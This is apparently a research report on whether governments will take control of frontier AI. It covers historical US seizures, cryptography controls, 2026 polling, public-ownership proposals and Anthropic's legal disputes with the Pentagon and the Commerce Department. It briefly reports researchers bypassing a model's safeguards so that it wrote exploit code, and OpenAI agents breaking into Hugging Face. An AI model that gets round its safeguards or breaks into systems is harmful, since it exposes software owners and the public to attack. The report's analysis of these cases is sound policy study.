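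By the end of the war the Navy owned most of the country's coastal stations. As Howeth explains, it still needed a law to stop Marconi from building new ones once its wartime powers ended. Most naval officials then switched to supporting a strong private company under American control. Such a company would address their fear of British dominance without a state monopoly, and their support led to the creation of the Radio Corporation of America in late 1919. A state-owned AI project could have the same weakness as the Navy's stations if private companies remained free to train competing models.

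The railroads show that a state can depend on an industry for decades without wanting to run it. Wilson took control of them in December 1917, when congestion was holding up war supplies. Congress promised the owners annual payments based on their average income over three earlier years, and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. Rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress refused. The owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, the same day the radio companies got their stations back.

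The government also took over the telephone and telegraph systems in July 1918 and returned them about a year later. The Purple Motes blog post *government takeover of all telephone systems* argues that no specific wartime need clearly justified the takeover. A government that has used emergency powers on one industry may find it easier to use them on another.

### The steel seizure and the duty to pay

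In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman thought a halt in production would endanger American soldiers. Hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them, now on behalf of the United States.

The companies sued. On June 2, 55 days after Truman's order, the Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. Black also wrote that the president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private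 property to keep factories running at home. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Courts have since relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category. A president who took over an AI company under a clear statute would have a much stronger legal case than Truman did, so it matters how far existing laws such as the Defense Production Act reach.

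Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. Courts usually set the amount by market value. The rule also applies to temporary seizures. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a mining company for losses during a government takeover in 1943, although the company's managers had stayed in charge of daily operations.

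Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because only Congress can provide the money for compensation. Seizing a leading AI company could be enormously expensive, since its market value includes what investors hope its future models will earn. Ordinary regulation usually requires no compensation, which gives a government a strong financial reason to prefer it to ownership.

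### Cryptography

The US government initially controlled cryptography, the science of secret codes, but later lost that control. Government agencies did nearly all the advanced American research until the 1970s. Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), describes how that changed.

In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Within two years, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a practical version, RSA. The NSA immediately saw a threat to its ability to read foreign messages. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of the research, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over such work. The NSA backed down when an official challenged the claim.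 An NSA employee also warned an engineering society that papers at its next conference might break the law, but the conference went ahead.

The following year the NSA tried to classify inventions that two researchers outside government had applied to patent. It withdrew both orders after public protests. Many academics later agreed to show the agency their papers before publication, but the scheme was voluntary, and the agency suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers.

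The NSA had more success with products. At its insistence, IBM more than halved the length of the secret key in the algorithm that became the national encryption standard in 1977. A shorter key makes a code easier to break by trying every possible key. Export rules also barred companies from selling their strongest encryption abroad. This weakened security within the United States as well, because many companies made only one version of a product, designed to meet the export limits.

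In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls but let law enforcement agencies obtain the keys. All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were negative, and a poll found that 80% of the public opposed it. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to start the market, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling strong encryption. One count from the period found 210 cryptographic products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it. American companies complained that they were losing sales to competitors because of the export rules, and in January 2000 the government greatly relaxed those rules.

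The US government lost this fight over encryption even though the NSA understood the technology better than almost anyone and objected within a year of the breakthrough. The breakthrough was an idea that fit in a journal article, and foreign programmers could use it as easily as Americans could. Opposition to the controls also grew as more people and businesses learned what encryption could do and wanted it for themselves. If the public comes to value AI in the same way, state control could become harder.

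The state kept some influence. Its rules probably left weaker products in use for years, and documents leaked in 2013 showed that several companies had helped the NSA get access to user data.

### Leung's comparison of three technologies

Leung studied cryptography alongside aerospace and biotechnology to see whether states, companies and researchers behave in predictable ways as a powerful technology matures. Leung's thesis concerns "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses, can create great wealth and affect national security. Leung rated seven candidates on these three qualities and chose the three that rated highest overall. Leung left out nuclear technology because it rated high for wealth and security but low for range of uses.

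Each case study covers the United States and divides the technology's history into three phases. In the first, researchers make the basic discoveries, often with public money. In the second, companies turn the discoveries into products and sell them around the world. In the third, a few companies dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify. Leung compared changes in each group's goals, research funding, ability to innovate and legal position, and in the public pressure on it.

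In all three cases, private research funding became more important as public funding declined. The state came to depend on companies for the best technology and tried harder to keep that technology from foreign rivals, most often through export controls. Researchers tended to have the most influence at the start and lose it as companies took over the work.

The state kept the most control in aerospace, which began as a military technology. Aerospace companies needed government contracts to survive, so officials could influence what they built by choosing what to buy. Biotechnology began in universities, and the government mostly left it alone at first. In the 1970s, when scientists worried about combining DNA from different organisms, they largely set their own safety rules. Officials became much more concerned after the anthrax attacks of 2001, almost half a century after the discovery of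 DNA's structure. They then restricted foreign researchers' access and, later, funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

Leung found only inconsistent evidence that public concern made a difference. Fear of bioterrorism led to tighter rules for biotechnology, whereas concern about privacy led some technology companies to resist the NSA and the FBI. Aerospace companies faced little public pressure. This counts against a simple link between public awareness and state control, because the effect seems to depend on whether people fear the technology or the government more.

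In the thesis, Leung also predicted that the US government would restrict AI exports, that some AI companies would work willingly with the military while others refused, and that AI researchers would lose influence. The last prediction went against a common view at the time. In 2018 Google had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Leung thought this might be an exception, and noted that Amazon and Microsoft had kept government contracts despite similar protests.

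The prediction about exports has held up well, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export control law. But this gives only limited support to Stein-Perlman, because in Leung's cases the state restricted where a technology could go and bought what it needed from private companies. It did not take over any of the three industries.

Leung based the model partly on earlier scholarship and partly on "general intuition", then refined it using the same three histories. The histories fit the model, but this is weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction about a new case would be.

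### How far the precedents apply to AI

Historical cases cannot provide a reliable probability that states will take control of AI, because there are too few of them and all those discussed here are American. People also tend to remember cases in which the state intervened dramatically, such as the Manhattan Project, and are less likely to count technologies that companies developed without any threat of a takeover. Leung considered microprocessors as one of seven candidates, for example, but excluded them from the final three because of their low rating for security relevance. Including more such cases would make state control look rarer. However, Leung's selection also leaves out the atomic bomb, the best example of lasting state control, and that omission makes state control look less common than it was.

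The cases are more useful as evidence of what makes control possible. Every American takeover of a private industry described above happened during a war and lasted less than three years. A government that acts only in a war or similar emergency might not take control before an intelligence explosion starts. But even a brief takeover could satisfy the prediction if it began in time.

The government financed the Manhattan Project and was its only customer, whereas AI companies get most of their money from investors and private customers. A government that wants to own frontier AI must therefore take it from owners who can demand compensation and go to court, as the steel companies did. AI also has many civilian users, who might object to losing access, just as encryption users objected to the Clipper chip. Leung acknowledged that AI could break the historical pattern, either because one company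 becomes rich enough to resist the state or because rivalry with China helps the government organize the industry more successfully than before.

Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A trained model is a set of files that a thief can steal, and the ideas behind it spread through published papers and employees who change jobs. AI resembles cryptography in this respect, but the data centers that train frontier models are more like the uranium and plutonium plants of the 1940s, because a government can find and guard them. The precedents suggest that states would find it easier to control the training of the most advanced models than to stop older ones from spreading. The American orders of mid-2026 restricted access to finished models, which is the harder approach.

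## Public opinion and the demand for public ownership

Public concern had no consistent effect on state control in Leung's histories. In 2026, most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but most also doubt that the government will manage AI well. Americans use AI more than they did a year earlier, worry about it more, and want stricter rules. Stein-Perlman's prediction depends most on the belief that AI will shift power between people, companies and states, but there is much less evidence about that belief.

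### Use and worry

Familiarity with AI has grown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, found that 51% had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. But people can use AI without knowing much about the industry. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), an online poll of 1,690 adults on June 18–19, found that 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's model Claude. A week before the poll, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two versions of Claude.

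Worry about AI has also spread. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in a Quinnipiac poll released on September 30. Between the last two polls, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model as too dangerous, the government issued its June order, and OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. These were some of the clearest demonstrations of AI's power so far, yet that share barely changed. However, a question about daily life may be a poor measure of their effect. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), a People's Policy Project essay in favor of nationalization, says the Hugging Face break-in made people more concerned.

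Views on the speed of AI development were also fairly steady during 2026. In February, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Much of the worry is about work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. In September, 73% said they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own.

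### Priority at the ballot box

These fears have not made AI a leading political issue. In a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% put it among their top two issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. PBS News reported that voters in the November midterm elections most often named the economy as the top issue, followed by the state of democracy.

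Data centers are the exception. They were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one in their community. PBS News reports that opposition in Annenberg Public Policy Center polling rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Brookings attributes part of this opposition to electricity bills and the cost of living. A voter can oppose a data center for those reasons without having an opinion about superintelligence. Stein-Perlman's guess that the American debate would focus on prosaic issues has held up well.

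Jain and colleagues argue that AI's larger dangers remain theoretical to voters who have not experienced them, and that a crisis could change opinion quickly. They compare AI to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If AI follows this pattern, the public may demand state control only after a disaster. If that disaster is part of an intelligence explosion, the demand could come too late for states to take control beforehand.

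### Beliefs about power

Pollsters seldom ask directly whether AI will change who holds power, but a few questions come close. In June 2026, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% technology companies. This is a large change in the direction the prediction requires, but "Big Tech" includes social media and online shopping, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to AI.

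The poll that Gold reported found that voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Few people would side with billionaires when offered that choice, and the poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. Wanting the public to decide is also different from wanting the government to decide. An October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked who should determine the development of superhuman AI. The top three choices were national regulators and international and independent scientific organizations, with AI companies fourth.

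Verasight found that 43% of adults were very concerned about "AI accelerating the development of even more powerful AI in unpredictable ways", which is very close to an intelligence explosion, and another 43% were somewhat concerned. But this was one item in a list of dangers, and majorities said they were at least somewhat concerned about every item. Respondents may not have thought about automated AI research before the pollster mentioned it.

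Of the concerns listed, people worried least about the United States falling behind China, with 25% very concerned and 35% not at all concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said competing with China was a highly important goal for the government's AI policy, while about eight in ten said this about keeping AI under human control. Rivalry with China is one of the main reasons officials might have for taking over AI, but it matters comparatively little to the public.

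### What people want the government to do

Support for regulation is broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Support for a pause depends more on how the question is asked. Just under two-thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. People who want some restriction may accept a pause when a poll offers nothing milder.

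Poll results on who should have authority over AI seem contradictory at first. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults on February 25, during Anthropic's dispute with the US military. More people opposed than supported emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government. By June, when the government was restricting Anthropic's models, Verasight found that far more people wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes than wanted companies to.

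| Proposal | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | ITIF, February 2026 | 35% support, 45% oppose |
| Let AI companies forbid uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | ITIF, February 2026 | 53% in favor, 29% would give the military full access |
| Let the federal government block the release of a risky AI system | Verasight, June 2026 | 81% support, 19% oppose |
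| Give the government the final say in safety disputes with AI companies | Verasight, June 2026 | 49% government, 15% companies, 35% unsure |
| Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The results are consistent if people care more about limiting AI than about who limits it. In February the company wanted limits and the government wanted fewer, but by June the government was imposing them. If this interpretation is right, the public would support state control when it restrains AI and oppose it when the state wants to use AI more freely, for example in weapons. This is tentative, because different pollsters asked different questions four months apart.

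When Verasight asked about the June dispute, 56% of respondents said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion on whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if "the model" was safe. These people could later support either side, depending on what they hear. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that majorities of every age group lacked confidence in official policy.

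### Proposals for a public stake

Few pollsters ask about nationalizing AI companies outright. Most of the debate in 2026 was about giving the public shares in them. It began in April, when OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" whose proceeds "could be distributed directly to citizens", according to Fortune (2026). AI companies would donate shares to start the fund. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also privately suggested a government stake to officials.

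On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a compulsory version, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold its voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* reports that the fund would pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations.

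The two plans differ greatly in how much control they would create. OpenAI presented its fund as a way to share profits. Sanders's fund would have seats on company boards, could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, and could win a vote with support from any other shareholder. The commission might use this power to stop a training run, but if it stayed independent of elected officials, the president would not gain the same power. A commission that cared mainly about the annual payments might want companies to develop AI faster.

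On June 5, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and added, "It would be a beautiful thing." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that his administration already had stakes in roughly 20 private companies. According to Fortune, the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold shares in AI companies directly, or would have to use another government-linked body.

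That same week, Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized." Karp thought they were bringing this on themselves by boasting that AI had let them fire much of their workforce. In his account, the threat comes from anger about jobs, a different cause from the one Stein-Perlman had in mind, though it could have the same effect.

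Verasight (2026) polled people about Sanders's idea on the day he introduced the bill and the day after. It asked half the sample about an unnamed senator's proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported it. The other half read the same proposal with Sanders's name attached, and 64% supported it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even in that half, 48% of Republicans were in favor.

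The question didn't mention voting rights, board seats or any arguments against the plan, and it described the owner as the public, not the government. Redistribution usually polls better in the abstract than in detail, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). Much of the plan's appeal may be financial. In another Verasight poll, of 1,000 adults in July, the most popular of seven AI policies was a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that about 40% chose it.

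The Next Web also judged in July that the Sanders bill would not pass in the current Congress. In late August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who is not the senator, still described a federal share of the companies as something "some observers have proposed". Their own plan, published in Schneier on Security, would give the state much more control by having it take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee the companies' research, and public utilities like those for water or electricity would run their computers. Officials would limit training resources according to public benefit and stop pursuing AGI. Staff would receive civil service pay, so many of the best researchers might leave for any private laboratories that survived.

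### The case against public ownership

In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argues that full ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships are versions of the same mistake. Nobody knows in advance which AI designs, products or companies will turn out best, he argues, and competition is how people find out. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and it would probably favor companies with political connections. Thierer also fears for free speech, since AI systems increasingly handle what people read and write. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

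David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected on June 5, hours before Trump's remark. He wrote that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and might leave Americans with a social credit system like China's. The objection gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. A government that already has police and courts would also control the best tools for watching its citizens, and the companies could no longer refuse to help the way Anthropic did in its dispute with the military.

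Other objections are financial. The Next Web reports that critics fear seizing half of a company's shares would discourage investment and push AI development abroad. Lichtenberg points out that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. If the government bought shares in such a company, it might be rescuing the investors.

Supporters can answer some of these objections. Sanders's bill would take shares without paying for them and make the companies bear any fall in the shares' value. Sanders also notes that more than 100 sovereign wealth funds already exist, including Norway's and Alaska's. But if the public mainly wants a share of the money, a tax would provide it without giving officials any say over AI. Thierer's and Sacks's arguments are strongest against the state using its shares to direct what companies build, which is the kind of ownership that would make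 the prediction true.

### Whether public pressure moved the government

Some evidence suggests that politicians were responding to voters. In May 2026, Fortune reported that Trump was considering government review of models before release and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was backing a bill to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. It described both as reactions to growing public concern. Lichtenberg writes that Republican strategists were watching polls showing growing unease about AI among Trump's supporters. Trump endorsed equity stakes three days after Sanders announced his plan.

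Other explanations fit the same events. Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April gave officials a security reason to review models, whatever voters thought. The June executive order focused on hacking, whereas much of the public's worry is about jobs. OpenAI had suggested a public stake before Sanders did, so the idea did not come only from the public. Politicians can also shape public opinion, as when their attacks on AI companies make voters more hostile.

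Trump opposed slowing AI development, one of the public's clearest preferences, because he feared China would gain an advantage. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. Public opinion about the speed of development was much the same in February as in October, so it cannot easily explain why the government began to intervene in June.

The public seems to have pushed hardest for restrictions, especially on data centers, where voters know what they oppose and local officials can often stop it. Restricting data centers could slow frontier training by making computing power scarcer, but it would not give the national government control of a training run. Sanders also sought restrictions in September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pressure to share profits has led to popular proposals that a president has praised, but many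 of them could leave companies in charge of their technology. Support for state control of releases is high when pollsters ask about it, but few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so politicians may lose little by ignoring that support.

Surveys alone cannot show what caused a policy. Verasight's split-sample experiment measures only how Sanders's name affects answers. Better evidence would come from asking the same question before and after a major AI incident, then checking whether politicians with the most worried voters changed their positions first. Records of what officials discussed before issuing an order would also help, particularly if the officials mentioned polls as often as security briefings.

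## US orders to a single company in 2026

In 2026 the US government came closest to controlling an AI company in two disputes with Anthropic. The Pentagon tried to dictate what the military could use Anthropic's model Claude for, and the Commerce Department later decided who could use two of the company's newest models. Because Anthropic objected both times, the disputes are good evidence of what the government can make an unwilling developer do.

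### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

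Only the contract ruled out these two uses. After Anthropic handed over the finished model, the company could not see what the military asked, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its contractors therefore had custody of a working copy.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on surveillance of Americans and on weapons. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that could kill by mistake. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

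The main argument for the Pentagon's position is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that a company cannot build itself into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to similar charges by saying that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offering to help it switch to another supplier.

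Whether Anthropic had a veto depends on how good the alternatives to its models were. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If so, one company's refusal would be an inconvenience. A refusal would matter far more if one developer's model were much better than any other, which could happen early in an intelligence explosion.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

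On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

The 1950 act gives the president power over essential materials. It also lets the president demand information from industry and make a company fill a government order before other customers' orders. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review notes. These reports gave the government information about the developers' work but no power to direct it.

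Hegseth's threat went much further, and it is unclear whether the act would have supported it. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms, not faster delivery. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale or orders something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that it did not provide an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that the model was the same and only the contract would change.

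That answer would not work if the model's training made it refuse a task. The Pentagon would then need Anthropic to train a different model, and Anthropic could object that the act covers only the supply of existing products, or that the government was forcing it to express values it rejected. If courts still sided with the government, the president could order a developer to train a model to official specifications, a power the government has so far lacked.

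Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on what the act allows. Fortune speculated that using the act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### The supply-chain designations

Amodei refused the terms on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began blocking Claude the same day.

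The Pentagon relied on two laws. The first, Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military computer systems to reduce supply-chain risk, defined as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. The secretary must first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company can challenge an exclusion under that act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington.

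Under Secretary Emil Michael made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and complained that the company had insisted on its own terms and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

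### Two courts disagree

In late March the California court temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

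On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case before her largely in Anthropic's favor. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and exceeded its powers under Section 3252. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Lin also found that Anthropic had no way to access a model it had already delivered. The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic to ensure its models' integrity, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism.

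Lin also thought the government's conduct undermined its case. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on September 25. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk under the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes the same disagreement at a hearing in May. Katsas worried that a model might be unpredictable whatever its maker intended, and Rao called it "a fundamental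 black box". Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The judges disagreed about whether the government needs evidence of ill will before it can exclude a supplier. As in the steel case, the rulings depended largely on what Congress had authorized, and because the two courts were applying different laws, neither ruling automatically cancels the other. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but could not forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

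On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, but that is a small sample, and full courts rarely agree to rehear cases.

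Neither designation required Anthropic to drop its two restrictions. The government punished the company for refusing to drop them but did not get what it had asked for. This is a poor result for a state that wants control of AI, because excluding a developer from government work also means giving up the use of its models.

### Mythos Preview as a demonstration of power

The government soon had a reason to want Anthropic's models back. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

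Mythos was a clear case of legible power, because officials can easily see why hacking matters. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, even though Trump had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology less than two months earlier. In May the government was defending the risk label in court while working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

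Mythos affected policy beyond these agencies. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks in spring and early summer, as officials developed the approach in Trump's June 2 executive order on testing new models. The Cairo Review names Mythos as the main reason a US-China dialogue on governing frontier models was discussed at the mid-May presidential summit in Beijing.

These events support Stein-Perlman's claim that visibly powerful AI makes state control more likely. The government paid closer attention soon after a striking demonstration, and hacking was central to its response. But it first responded by using the model and seeking earlier access to the next ones. Officials had little need to take over a company that was already offering them its best model.

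### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a more advanced model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on the safeguards, and the US and British governments helped test them.

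At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received the directive to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for Americans too, which the directive did not require.

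Under US export law, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, although a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. The government can therefore act much faster through export controls than through the supply-chain laws. Governments normally use export controls on goods such as chips. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, by several accounts, this was the first time a government had used them on particular AI models.

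The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Cairo Review says officials may also have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been a main reason for the government's action.

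Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that the government had given it only spoken evidence. It argued that perfect protection is probably impossible for any developer, so withdrawing every model with a bypass like this would stop nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

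Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its test results are specific enough for the government to check. The government has the stronger argument about uncertainty. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Outsiders quickly found one gap in them, so officials could reasonably worry about others, especially since Anthropic expected someone to find a much broader bypass eventually.

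That argument justifies a pause more easily than a ban on foreigners. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and many of the foreigners who lost access were ordinary customers. The nationality rule makes more sense as a consequence of export law, which was the law officials had available when they wanted to stop a release quickly.

### How the models came back

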